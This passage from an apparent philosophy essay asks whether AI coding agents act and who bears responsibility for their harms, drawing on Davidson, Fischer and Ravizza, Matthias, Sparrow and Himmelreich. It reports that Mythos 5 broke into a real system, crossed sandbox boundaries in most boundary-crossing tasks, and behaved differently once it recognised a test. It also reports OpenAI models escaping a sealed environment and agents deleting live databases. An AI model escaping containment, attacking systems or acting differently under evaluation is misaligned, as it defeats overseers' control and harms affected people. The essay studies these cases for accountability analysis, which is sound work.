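A disposition also has to be relative to a situation. In the simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 usually caused harm. Anthropic's July search found only six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which looks like extremely bad luck. The two results are compatible if it was rare for a model that couldn't finish its task to have a real system within reach. Mackie would say they belong to different causal fields.

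Part of what resampling attributes to the model results from a decision by its developer. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one was trained on exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding a model for accepting that an impossible task is impossible. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now regards this as a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with a wider set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

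### How far to trust the rates

The harm rates from whole simulated exercises could be too high or too low. In Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably made harm more common than it would be in a fixed environment. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning also correctly described the environment, or the people in it, as fake, so these runs can't show how often the same model would do harm if its reasoning treated everything as real.

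The newer models' rates may be too low. Järviniemi and colleagues found that these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise a test of their alignment, and they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that. If a model behaves better because it has recognised a test, its rate in the test doesn't measure how it tends to behave elsewhere.

Anthropic trained the models, commissioned the tests and wrote both assessments of its own incidents. The September assessment was less flattering to its models than the July one, which makes it more believable. UK AISI's investigation adds support because it reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5, but UK AISI had opened the internet access in its own incident and had an interest in how people divided the blame. Still, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) does not blame only the model, and says that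 test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is supposed to provide an independent view. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts. By early December, METR had apparently published no findings on either set of incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about the OpenAI incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

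### Open access as a condition throughout

The open connection was a but-for cause of all of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic still holds that none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its reruns can't show how much the connection contributed relative to the model, because the connection was open in every rerun.

Experiments of this kind can't divide the harm into shares and show that the model was, say, 60% of the cause, because the effects of different changes can overlap. As a rough illustration, if the simulated rates are accurate and a sealed environment lets nothing out, sealing the environment would reduce Mythos 5's rate from 82% to zero. Leaving it open and using Mythos 5.1 instead would reduce the rate to 33%. These reductions of 82 and 49 percentage points add up to 131, more than the original 82, because either change alone would have made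 many of the same runs harmless.

A check on each action would have prevented some of the harm even with the connection open. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic estimates that this mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

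A sealed environment may also let something out, and how well the seal works depends partly on the disposition of the model inside. In simulated coding and engineering tasks that could be completed only by crossing the environment's boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. OpenAI's models got out of a real sealed environment.

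## Whether the model, the software or the two together act

People who write that a model "broke into" a company or "got out" of a sealed environment are describing the model as acting. On premise (A) of the rival argument, this seems to be a figure of speech, because a model's output is text and text changes nothing by itself. Whether the description is literally true depends on what an action is and which part of the system is supposed to be acting.

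### What makes an event an action

Most philosophers of action start from an account that Donald Davidson developed in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, on this account, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If someone intentionally turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar by doing so, both are things they did. If the heating system in the cello example acts at all, it heated the living room intentionally and cracked the cello unintentionally.

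The standard theory adds that behaviour is intentional if the agent's beliefs and desires, or an intention, cause it in the right way. Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed with the example of a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to get rid of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His intention causes the movement, but he doesn't let go on purpose.

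Suppose a model outputs one tool call to turn on the heat in the living room. On the standard theory, this is an action only if the model has something like a belief that the user means the living room and a desire to do what the user wants, and if these produced the call.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) denies that models have such states, and compares their output to a thermometer's reading of 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet argues that a model's words also get their meaning from people, because training on text relates tokens only to other tokens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's contrary view that a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states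 and things in the world, so the words do refer to those things. The paper replies that this wouldn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, and finds no strong evidence of real agency.

Keshet's point about tokens seems weaker for agentic systems than for chatbots. If a coding agent gets a file's name wrong, it gets an error message, and the error depends on which files exist. The message is still text, though, so this may not satisfy Keshet.

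Sampling also matters to the standard theory. When the three-action agent outputs "delete" at T = 1, its scores make "ask" 148 times as likely as "delete". Even if those scores reflected real desires, the random draw picked an action they made unlikely, so the output looks more like the climber's loosening hand than a decision. That comparison doesn't fit Mythos 5, which caused severe harm in most of its simulated exercises.

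### Less demanding accounts

Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to something when doing so predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's version, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The paper reports that the probabilities that models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs in this sense, especially for highly capable models. It tested this on decision problems, which are a small part of what people use models for.

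A single heating call gives an observer little behaviour to predict. Still, the hypothesis that the model took the user to mean the living room is testable, since it implies that the call would have named the study if the user had. An observer needs no similar hypothesis about the wrapper, because everything it does can be predicted from its few lines of code.

Keshet objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. This is a reasonable objection to holding a model responsible, but a weaker one to the claim that the model acts, because on Dennett's view we can attribute agency to a system as long as doing so successfully predicts its behavior.

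In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed criteria for agency that don't mention minds. An agent has to be interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside trigger) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules it follows). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of detail in its description.

A model that returns one tool call is interactive. But it is not autonomous, because it does nothing until a program sends it text, and it is not adaptable, because the trained network stays the same afterwards. A coding agent that works for an hour without further requests and saves notes for its next session can meet all three criteria, largely because of the software around the model.

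A theory of agency can exclude AI without requiring a mind. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' theory of "minimal agency", bacteria are agents because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. A coding agent doesn't qualify because neither the model nor its wrapper has a metabolism to maintain.

### Three places to look for the agent

The model may be what acts, since its output selects the function the software runs and the inputs to it. *Role Architectures*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues against this for models trained only to predict text, because such training gives them no preference between one state of the world and another. These models can still play the role of an agent when the text calls for one. The essay notes that further training on human feedback could create strong preferences. Developers now train models on whole tasks,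 often with rewards for completing them, so the argument applies much less to current models.

It is also unclear what "the model" refers to. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six things people might mean by an AI's self, including the trained weights, a single instance, a character and the system with its scaffold. The weights are a poor candidate for what deleted PocketOS's database, because the same weights were serving many other customers at the time. A single instance is more plausible, but the model keeps nothing between requests, so a hundred requests form one instance only because the wrapper resends the record each time.

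Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, consider the simplest case, a model that receives one prompt and returns one reply, with no memory or tools. That exchange is the only evidence of an agent, and it is hard to separate the agent from the prompt or from the environment the prompt describes.

A second possibility is that the whole system acts. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that a "language agent" keeps its beliefs, desires, plans and observations as English sentences in files. A sentence serves as a belief, a desire or a plan because of how the program has the model process it. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident has a backstory and a growing record of memories. The software has a model score the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a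 plan for each day. One resident, Sam Moore, starts a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their safety argument needs only systems that behave as if they had beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, such systems can really have beliefs and desires. It concedes that some functionalists would disagree because the systems' internal workings are so unlike a human's.

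However, reading a sentence in a file is not enough to establish that it is a belief. Suppose a program reversed every goal before storing it and again before acting on it. A file that read "keep the database" would then lead the system to delete the database. The sentence has its role only because of the code around it, which supports treating the whole system as the agent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether a very advanced model might secretly promote its own goals while planning something like a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely because the model receives no indication that its outputs drive an agent's actions, so it would have no incentive to mislead and would not know which answers would steer the agent. That premise was reasonable for Smallville, where a typical request might be to rate the importance of some sentences.

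In most agentic systems now, the model has information about the software around it, because requests describe the available tools and developers train models to call them. The prompts in Anthropic's security tests even described the environment, though wrongly. This doesn't show that models secretly steer the systems they are part of, but a lack of information about the software is no longer a reason to think they don't.

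The same change affects which part of the system counts as the agent. Smallville's software divided deliberation into steps and set when the model did each one. The software around a current coding agent's model mostly runs a loop, and the model's output determines the plan, the next step and when to stop. Much of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini credited to the architecture therefore now comes from training.

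The last possibility is that only people act, and the system is their tool. If a user starts a coding agent and it deletes a database, the user may have unintentionally deleted the database, just as the person in the burglar example unintentionally alerted the burglar by turning on the light.

The tool view works well when nothing else makes a choice between the person's act and the result. If the user had hired a contractor who chose to delete the database, most people would say that the contractor deleted it. The tool view therefore depends on the disputed claim that the model's selection of a step isn't a choice like the contractor's.

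### Swapping the parts

An investigator can compare the three views by replacing one part of the system and keeping the other. If the wrapper and the text stay the same but the model changes, the behaviour can change completely, as it did when Opus 5 replaced Mythos 5 in the log of its break-in. If the model stays the same but the three-action agent gets a read-only credential, the model outputs "delete" as often as before, but no file is deleted. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold and treats the agent's behaviour as the result of both.

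If the model is the agent, moving it to new software should leave the same agent with different equipment, like a surgeon who changes hospitals. This fits the tendencies that training produces, which stay with the model, but not goals and memories. If someone moved Claude Opus 4.6 from PocketOS's session into an empty chat window, nothing about the task would carry over. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a trait such as a focus on privacy can't constrain the next action unless it is effectively present in the scaffold, for example in the current instructions. That is plausible for instructions but too strong for trained tendencies, since Mythos 5 and Opus 5 behaved differently when given the same text.

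If the whole system is the agent, replacing the model should change the agent's abilities but not which agent it is. Sam Moore would presumably still be running for office if a better model read his memories. The break-ins are harder to describe this way, because changing the model changed whether the system would attack a stranger, and that seems more like a change of character than of ability.

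On the tool view, giving software a new model is like fitting better brakes to a car. Replacing a part can change how any machine behaves, so swapping models can't refute the tool view. It can show what the behaviour depends on, but not whether the behaviour is an action.

In long tasks, the model and the software together are probably the best candidate for what acts. Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions depended on the model at every step and on the wrapper's record of earlier steps. For a single call to turn on the heating, it seems more natural to say that the user turned it on with a tool that guessed which room to heat.

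### Replaying a choice

Keshet also argues that models don't act because random sampling makes a model's output indeterminate without making the model its author. This seems right, but it shows only that random sampling can't make a model an agent. Showing that randomness prevents agency would take a further argument, and the closest one in philosophy is about people.

Peter van Inwagen's "rollback argument", from 2000, is a challenge to the view that free choices must be undetermined, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one option open. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she lies. God then returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets events run again, many times. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, imagines that Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, so that the share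 appears to settle at about 30%. Buchak sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of lies will almost certainly settle at some definite value as the replays continue.
2. If it would settle at a definite value, then that value was the objective probability that she would lie on the original occasion.
3. If an act has a definite objective probability just before it happens, it isn't free.
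4. So an undetermined choice isn't free.

Buchak rejects the first premise. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which is why a biased coin's share of heads approaches its bias over many tosses. But the law applies only to events that already have a fixed probability, and van Inwagen needs to prove that Alice's choice has one. Nothing in the story rules out that she would lie once, then tell the truth nine times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times and so on. The share of lies would then swing between about 9% and 91% forever.

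Most critics reject the third premise instead. Laura Ekstrom argues that "chance" can mean either that an event had a probability below 1 or that it happened without any purpose. Alice's lie is a matter of chance in the first sense, but she may still have planned it.

Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, argues that replaying a decision can show how much control someone has. Anne, Jan and Stan each see an assault on the way to an important meeting, and each stops to help. Anne is torn, and helps in about half of her replays. Jan firmly believes she should help, but helps in only about half of hers. Stan shares Jan's conviction and helps in 978 of 1,000 replays. Cogley concludes that Anne and Stan have more control than Jan, because their choices match the strength of their commitments.

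In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo defends a version of van Inwagen's argument. In his example, Clara switches on a machine that lights either a red or a white lamp at random. She may control whether a lamp comes on, but not which one. Shabo challenges anyone who believes in undetermined free choices to explain why Clara's choice is more up to her than the colour of the lamp. Cogley's answer may not satisfy him, since nothing about Stan before the choice distinguishes the 22 replays in which he walks on from the others.

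But even Shabo accepts that Clara acts when she makes an undetermined choice, and questions only whether the choice is up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* states that people exercise active control over what they do even when they act unfreely. So if the rollback argument succeeds, it shows that Clara's choice isn't free, but she still acts. In *My Way Precis*, John Martin Fischer writes that our status as agents shouldn't depend on "the subtle ruminations of theoretical physicists". It would be just as odd if a coding agent acted at temperature 0 but not at temperature 1.

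Perrier and Bennett argue, more practically, that agency normally requires consistent behaviour under identical conditions, which sampling makes hard to guarantee. This counts against a system whose goals change from run to run, but not much against one that pursues the same goal in slightly different ways, or against Stan.

Rerunning a model from a recorded point is only analogous to a rollback. Buchak's reply cannot be used for a model, because softmax gives each output a definite probability. If the text and settings stay fixed and each run makes a fresh draw, the share of each output will settle near its probability over many runs.

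In van Inwagen's thought experiment, God returns the whole universe to an earlier state. Rerunning a model restores less than that. The model and the text are the same, but the sampler gets new random numbers, and the results of tool calls are often simulated. A fully deterministic set-up would give the same output every time if everything were restored. Ordinary reruns show what the model does in slightly different circumstances, so they don't show that its output is undetermined in van Inwagen's sense.

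Another difference is that Alice's randomness arises somewhere in her own decision-making, whereas a model's comes from the sampler, outside the trained network. If the model alone is the agent, each draw happens to it, but if the agent is the whole system, the sampler is part of the agent and its draws shape the written reasoning that later steps follow from. Shabo imagines a device in Clara's brain that scrambles her deliberation and makes her options equally likely. An ordinary sampler doesn't do this, because it draws according to the probabilities that the network's scores produce, though an extremely high temperature would come close.

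### Responding to reasons

If randomness isn't what matters, something else has to distinguish control from its absence. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people control an action in the way responsibility requires if it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. A mechanism here is whatever process produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two parts of being responsive:

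- **Receptivity:** in a range of possible situations where there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person recognises it. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- **Reactivity:** in at least one such situation, the person recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it.

Their example is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million, the buyer should have recognised the price as a reason not to buy it. Someone who would recognise that reason at $5 million but not at $6 million isn't receptive in the right way, because that pattern of responses makes no sense.

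Edited reruns can test a model for similar patterns. Suppose an agent has the task of freeing disk space, and an investigator changes only the line that describes the largest folder. These invented figures show how often three different models might delete it:

| What the folder holds | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| temporary files | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| old drafts, with copies elsewhere | 71% | 12% | 95% |
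| the only copy of some family photos | 9% | 88% | 94% |
| the only copy of a customer database | 2% | 31% | 95% |

Model A deletes the database less often as the reason against deletion gets stronger, which is evidence that it responds to reasons. Model B is like the erratic ticket buyer. Model C doesn't respond to these reasons, even if its written reasoning mentions that the database is irreplaceable.

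Model A might be reacting just to the word "only". To check, the investigator could state the same facts in different words, and could also add "only" where it has no bearing on the task. If the model is responding to the facts, the rates should stay about the same in the first test and not change in the second. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording had large effects, which is evidence against responsiveness, at least for the models they tested.

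Signs that its target was real changed Mythos 5's reasoning but not its actions, which looks like receptivity without reactivity. But a plain instruction not to attack stopped it in most reruns. If that instruction counts as a reason, Mythos 5 passes the reactivity test, because the test requires only one situation in which a reason changes what it does.

Fischer and Ravizza justified this low bar by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many critics doubt that this is true of people, and Mythos 5 makes it look doubtful for models too. A model that reliably obeys prohibitions might still be unable to stop when the reason to stop is that someone would get hurt.

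In an example from Todd and Tognazzini, Tony can recognise everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. He passes the general test of receptivity, but it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you, because he couldn't recognise the one reason that mattered. They suggest also requiring the ability to recognise the actual reason. For a model, this means the investigator has to rerun the accident itself with that reason made clearer or stronger, because good results on other tasks aren't enough.

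*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) uses a much looser definition, on which a system responds to reasons if it adjusts its behaviour to new information or reasons for action. Read literally, that might include a thermostat. Keshet, by contrast, holds that no model responds to reasons, because statistical correlations govern its output and it doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. The point about statistics does little to show this, since Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the pattern of behaviour rather than what produces it. But their test also requires the system to recognise reasons. If that takes understanding, even Model A's sensible pattern of behaviour wouldn't prove that it understands.

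Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own, and reruns can't easily test that either. This is a particular problem if the agent is the whole system. For example, having a person approve deletions makes the system more responsive if that person looks at what is in the folder, but the responsiveness is that person's.

### Toddlers and dogs

A two-year-old who pushes a cup off a table to see it fall has acted, and so has a dog that digs up a lawn to reach a bone, but hardly anyone thinks either is morally responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions help explain why. The dog responds to food and a raised voice, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't treat the fact that the lawn belongs to someone as a reason to leave it alone. Harry Frankfurt drew a similar line between persons and other agents, arguing that only persons reflect on their desires and care which ones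 they act on.

Proof that the model acts is therefore not enough to establish step 6 of the case for blaming the model, because many things act without being responsible. The rival argument can succeed even if the model does act. A dog's owner may have to pay for a lawn the dog dug up. Similarly, someone can accept that the agent deleted PocketOS's database and still expect the companies, rather than the agent, to answer for it.

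## Moral responsibility when nobody foresaw the output

The case for blaming the model concludes, in step 6, that either the model is responsible or nobody is. The second possibility has the larger literature. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether unpredictable machines create responsibility gaps, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for it.

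Someone is usually to blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. A driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't to blame for the crash, because the driver had no control over it. A nurse who gives a patient a drug that the factory mislabelled isn't to blame either, because the nurse didn't know and had no reason to check. Being to blame is different from being answerable, which means owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology. Someone can be answerable even for a decision that was entirely reasonable.

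### Matthias's learning machines

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the usual way of assigning responsibility for what machines do doesn't work for machines that learn. The operator of an ordinary machine can control it because the manual describes what it will do. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In one of his examples of a machine that learns, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

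His argument has five premises:

1. Programmers know less and less about what their finished product contains, and can't check it for errors.
2. The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour, along with its original program.
3. A machine that has to adapt must learn while it works, so it will make mistakes while it works.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, has more information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
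5. Society can't do without such machines.

Matthias concludes that holding people responsible for what these machines do would be unjust, and that morality and law have to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

The first premise is even truer of language models than of the systems Matthias described, but a developer can still measure how often a model fails. The second is true of agents because the text in a session affects the output, though the integrator and the user write much of that text. The third mostly fails. A trained network doesn't change during a session, so Anthropic could test the same model that later deleted PocketOS's database. (An agent that saves notes for later sessions is a partial exception.)

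As for the fourth, watching every step is often impractical, but Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works without anyone watching. The fifth may be true of coding agents in general, but PocketOS could have worked without a token able to delete production data.

In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that we can predict these machines statistically, and answers that knowing "97% of elevators" work near their best doesn't guarantee against errors. But he relies on a similar statistical fact in his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias says it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if users know the program's limits. If a programmer can be excused because they chose a good balance of errors, choosing a bad one should count against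 them.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about their surrender and has its own reasons for attacking, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. If a human had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer of the risk. An autonomous system can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
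- **The commanding officer** gave orders that influenced the machine but didn't determine what it did. If it really chose its own target, the officer didn't control that choice.
- **The machine** can't be responsible because nobody can punish it.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow also makes a concession that is important for step 6. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't reliably predict it, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who decides to fire accepts that risk and remains responsible. Sparrow adds that randomness does not make a machine autonomous. So on his view, the people who took the risk remain responsible for a random output. To use his argument to blame the model, someone would have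 to show that the model has ends of its own and chooses according to them, not just that its output is random.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon still has enough control to be responsible for what it does. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome happens if they give the order and doesn't happen if they don't. An officer who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether it might bomb something, but not whether it bombs a particular target, since in similar situations it would have bombed another target or none.

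Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is obviously responsible for the death. The comparison is a little weak because someone was certain to die, whereas most people who start an agent expect nothing to go wrong. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be before this reasoning stops applying.

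A defender of the responsibility gap could also object that the outcome the officer controls, "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", covers every way the mission could go, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the drone flies. The officer would then be responsible for sending the drone, but nobody would be responsible for the deaths. Himmelreich largely accepts this, since he thinks the officer answers for taking the risk. That is still enough to reject the claim in step 6 that nobody is responsible. Similarly, the people who pointed a revolver at a cat and let a random device determine whether it fired couldn't predict the shot, but they were to blame for the risk.

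### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Nobody could have known that run 301 of the three-action agent would delete the database, but anyone who knew the probabilities could have expected a deletion at some point in 500 runs. The knowledge condition requires only that general expectation, because it is enough to prevent the harm. An operator who knows that some run will probably delete the database has a reason to remove the credential, add a confirmation step or keep a separate backup, even without knowing which run it will be.

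Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly it is described, though. Himmelreich argues that the officer could foresee the bombing because it is trivially true that mistakes might happen. But if foreseeing that "something might go wrong" is enough, every harm is foreseeable and nobody can plead ignorance. Almost nothing is foreseeable if someone has to predict that "the agent will find a domain token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a volume".

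A sensible level of detail for describing a foreseeable harm is one that lets someone choose a precaution. "An agent that can run commands may do something destructive with any credential it can read" is specific enough to justify moving the credentials. The integrator of the heating system likewise didn't have to think of cellos, because it was foreseeable that the model would guess the wrong room, and asking the user to confirm the room would have protected everything in it.

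This reasoning doesn't always lead to blame, because sometimes even the kind of harm is unforeseeable. Suppose an agent gives a file an ordinary name, and a forgotten program elsewhere in the company shuts down the servers whenever it finds a file with that name. The operator had no reason to look for such a program, so the shutdown is bad luck. This excuse weakens as accidents become public. Since the Replit and PocketOS deletions, an operator can hardly say that nobody could have expected a coding agent to delete a live database.

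The risk may also have been worth taking. Himmelreich describes the leader of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision but isn't to blame unless it was reckless or negligent. Similarly, a 0.6% chance of deletion per run may be acceptable if the database is a test copy that a script rebuilds every night. The same risk is much harder to justify for the only copy of customers' records, especially when a precaution would take almost no effort.

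Finally, someone may have misled the operator about the risk. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, and Sparrow says that a manufacturer who discloses a weapon's limits passes responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. By the same reasoning, if Crane relied on the guardrails that Cursor advertised, Cursor bears more of the blame for their failure. Crane's excuse would be weaker if he already knew about the earlier failures he cites, and it doesn't cover the production key on PocketOS's computer.

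### Two operators, one deletion

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a small business. Each gives the three-action agent a credential that allows deletion, with no confirmation step and no backup, and runs it 117 times. Each has about a 50% chance of losing their database, but only Ana loses hers.

They knew the same things and took the same risk, but most people would blame Ana more. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the name "moral luck" for cases like this, in which someone's blame seems to depend on something they didn't control. Himmelreich discusses the same difficulty as three claims that can't all be true. Applied to Ana, they are:

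1. Ana didn't control whether the agent deleted the database.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. Ana is responsible for the deletion.

People who accept moral luck about results reject the second claim, as do those who trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, such as granting the credential. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds people responsible for the risk. On his view, the outcome makes no difference to responsibility, so Ana and Ben are equally to blame.

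This seems right about blame, but Ana, unlike Ben, has customers to answer to, and she still owes them an explanation, an apology and an attempt to restore their records. Himmelreich quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that people must answer even for harms they cause by innocent accident.

Some of Ana's extra blame also comes from what other people know. The deletion is evidence that her set-up was careless, while Ben's customers have no reason to suspect that his was too. An audit of both systems would remove that difference, and Ben's clean record would be no defence. Someone who investigated only after losses would miss about half of the equally careless operators.

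### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard argues that there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to some person. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, he thinks it is a mistake to demand that somebody bear it.

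The second half of this argument may do little more than rename the problem. If a human contractor had wrongly deleted a company's records, the company could have demanded an explanation and compensation. A company that learns that nobody is a fitting target for its complaint has still lost that recourse. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, relate the debate to an older dispute about how important attitudes such as resentment are to responsibility.

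Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, criticise both sides. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" and those who dismiss the problem "deflationists", and they separate four gaps. The examples here apply their distinctions to agents:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | a person who deserves blame | everyone involved has a good excuse |
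| Moral accountability | a person who can explain their actions | an engineer can't explain a change that an agent made |
| Public accountability | an explanation from a public body | a council can't explain a decision made with a private company's agent |
| Active responsibility | people who know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | nobody thinks it is their job to check a token's permissions |

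The PocketOS accident probably left no culpability gap, since PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented it with information they had or could easily have found. But nobody at PocketOS had found out what the token could do, which left a gap in active responsibility before the accident that blaming someone afterwards wouldn't have closed.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are worth keeping. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with two dying patients may have time to save only one. Whoever decides may feel guilty either way, and other people may blame them unfairly. If a machine decides, nobody has to carry that burden, provided people don't then look for a human to blame.

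The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher answers that the choice to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is terrible, and that nobody deserved blame for a tragic choice in the first place. But he limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable machines. Deleting a customer database isn't a tragic choice, because no competing obligation required it. His argument therefore doesn't excuse anyone in these accidents.

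### Many hands and the nearest human

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that culpability gaps are older than AI. Large organisations have long had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has an excuse. Harm done by a self-driving car can involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, the agencies that set standards and license drivers, and other drivers whose data the system learned from.

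With agents, a common excuse is that someone else should have stopped the harm. The integrator assumes that the operator will limit the credential, the operator assumes that the tool provider will ask for confirmation, and the tool provider assumes that the wrapper has guardrails. Each assumption excuses the person who made it only if they had good reason to believe it. If none of them checked, all three were careless, and none is less careless because the others were too. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to many people being responsible for the same harm, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap.

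Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military can already divide responsibility through its chain of command. But Cursor, PocketOS and Railway had no common superior to assign duties among them. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable whenever an agent directly causes harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

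The danger is that people will blame whoever is nearest to the harm. Danaher cites Elish (2019), who calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human user absorbs the blame and protects the companies that designed and control the system. In Danaher's example, people blame the user of an automated driving system, who typically had no say in its design.

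Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions can easily create a moral crumple zone, where that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Suppose an employee has to approve 400 commands a day, and one of the commands they approve deletes a live database that the approval screen identified only by a string of characters. Whether the employee deserves blame depends on whether they had enough time and information to notice the problem, and the authority to refuse. If not, their employer or the integrator is more to blame for relying on a check that couldn't work.

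Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what a machine does. Holding that person responsible is fairer than blaming the employee, because the person volunteers and could presumably refuse to use the system. A chief executive's promise could settle who will apologise and arrange compensation, but it is less clear that a promise could make someone deserve blame for an act they couldn't have prevented.

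### Tracing intentions and recording causes

Two proposals from 2026 try to trace responsibility through everyone involved. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, starts from the fact that people set the goal of every machine learning system. He divides the process into five layers: choosing the goal, training, deployment, the user's request, and oversight afterwards. In his account, each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

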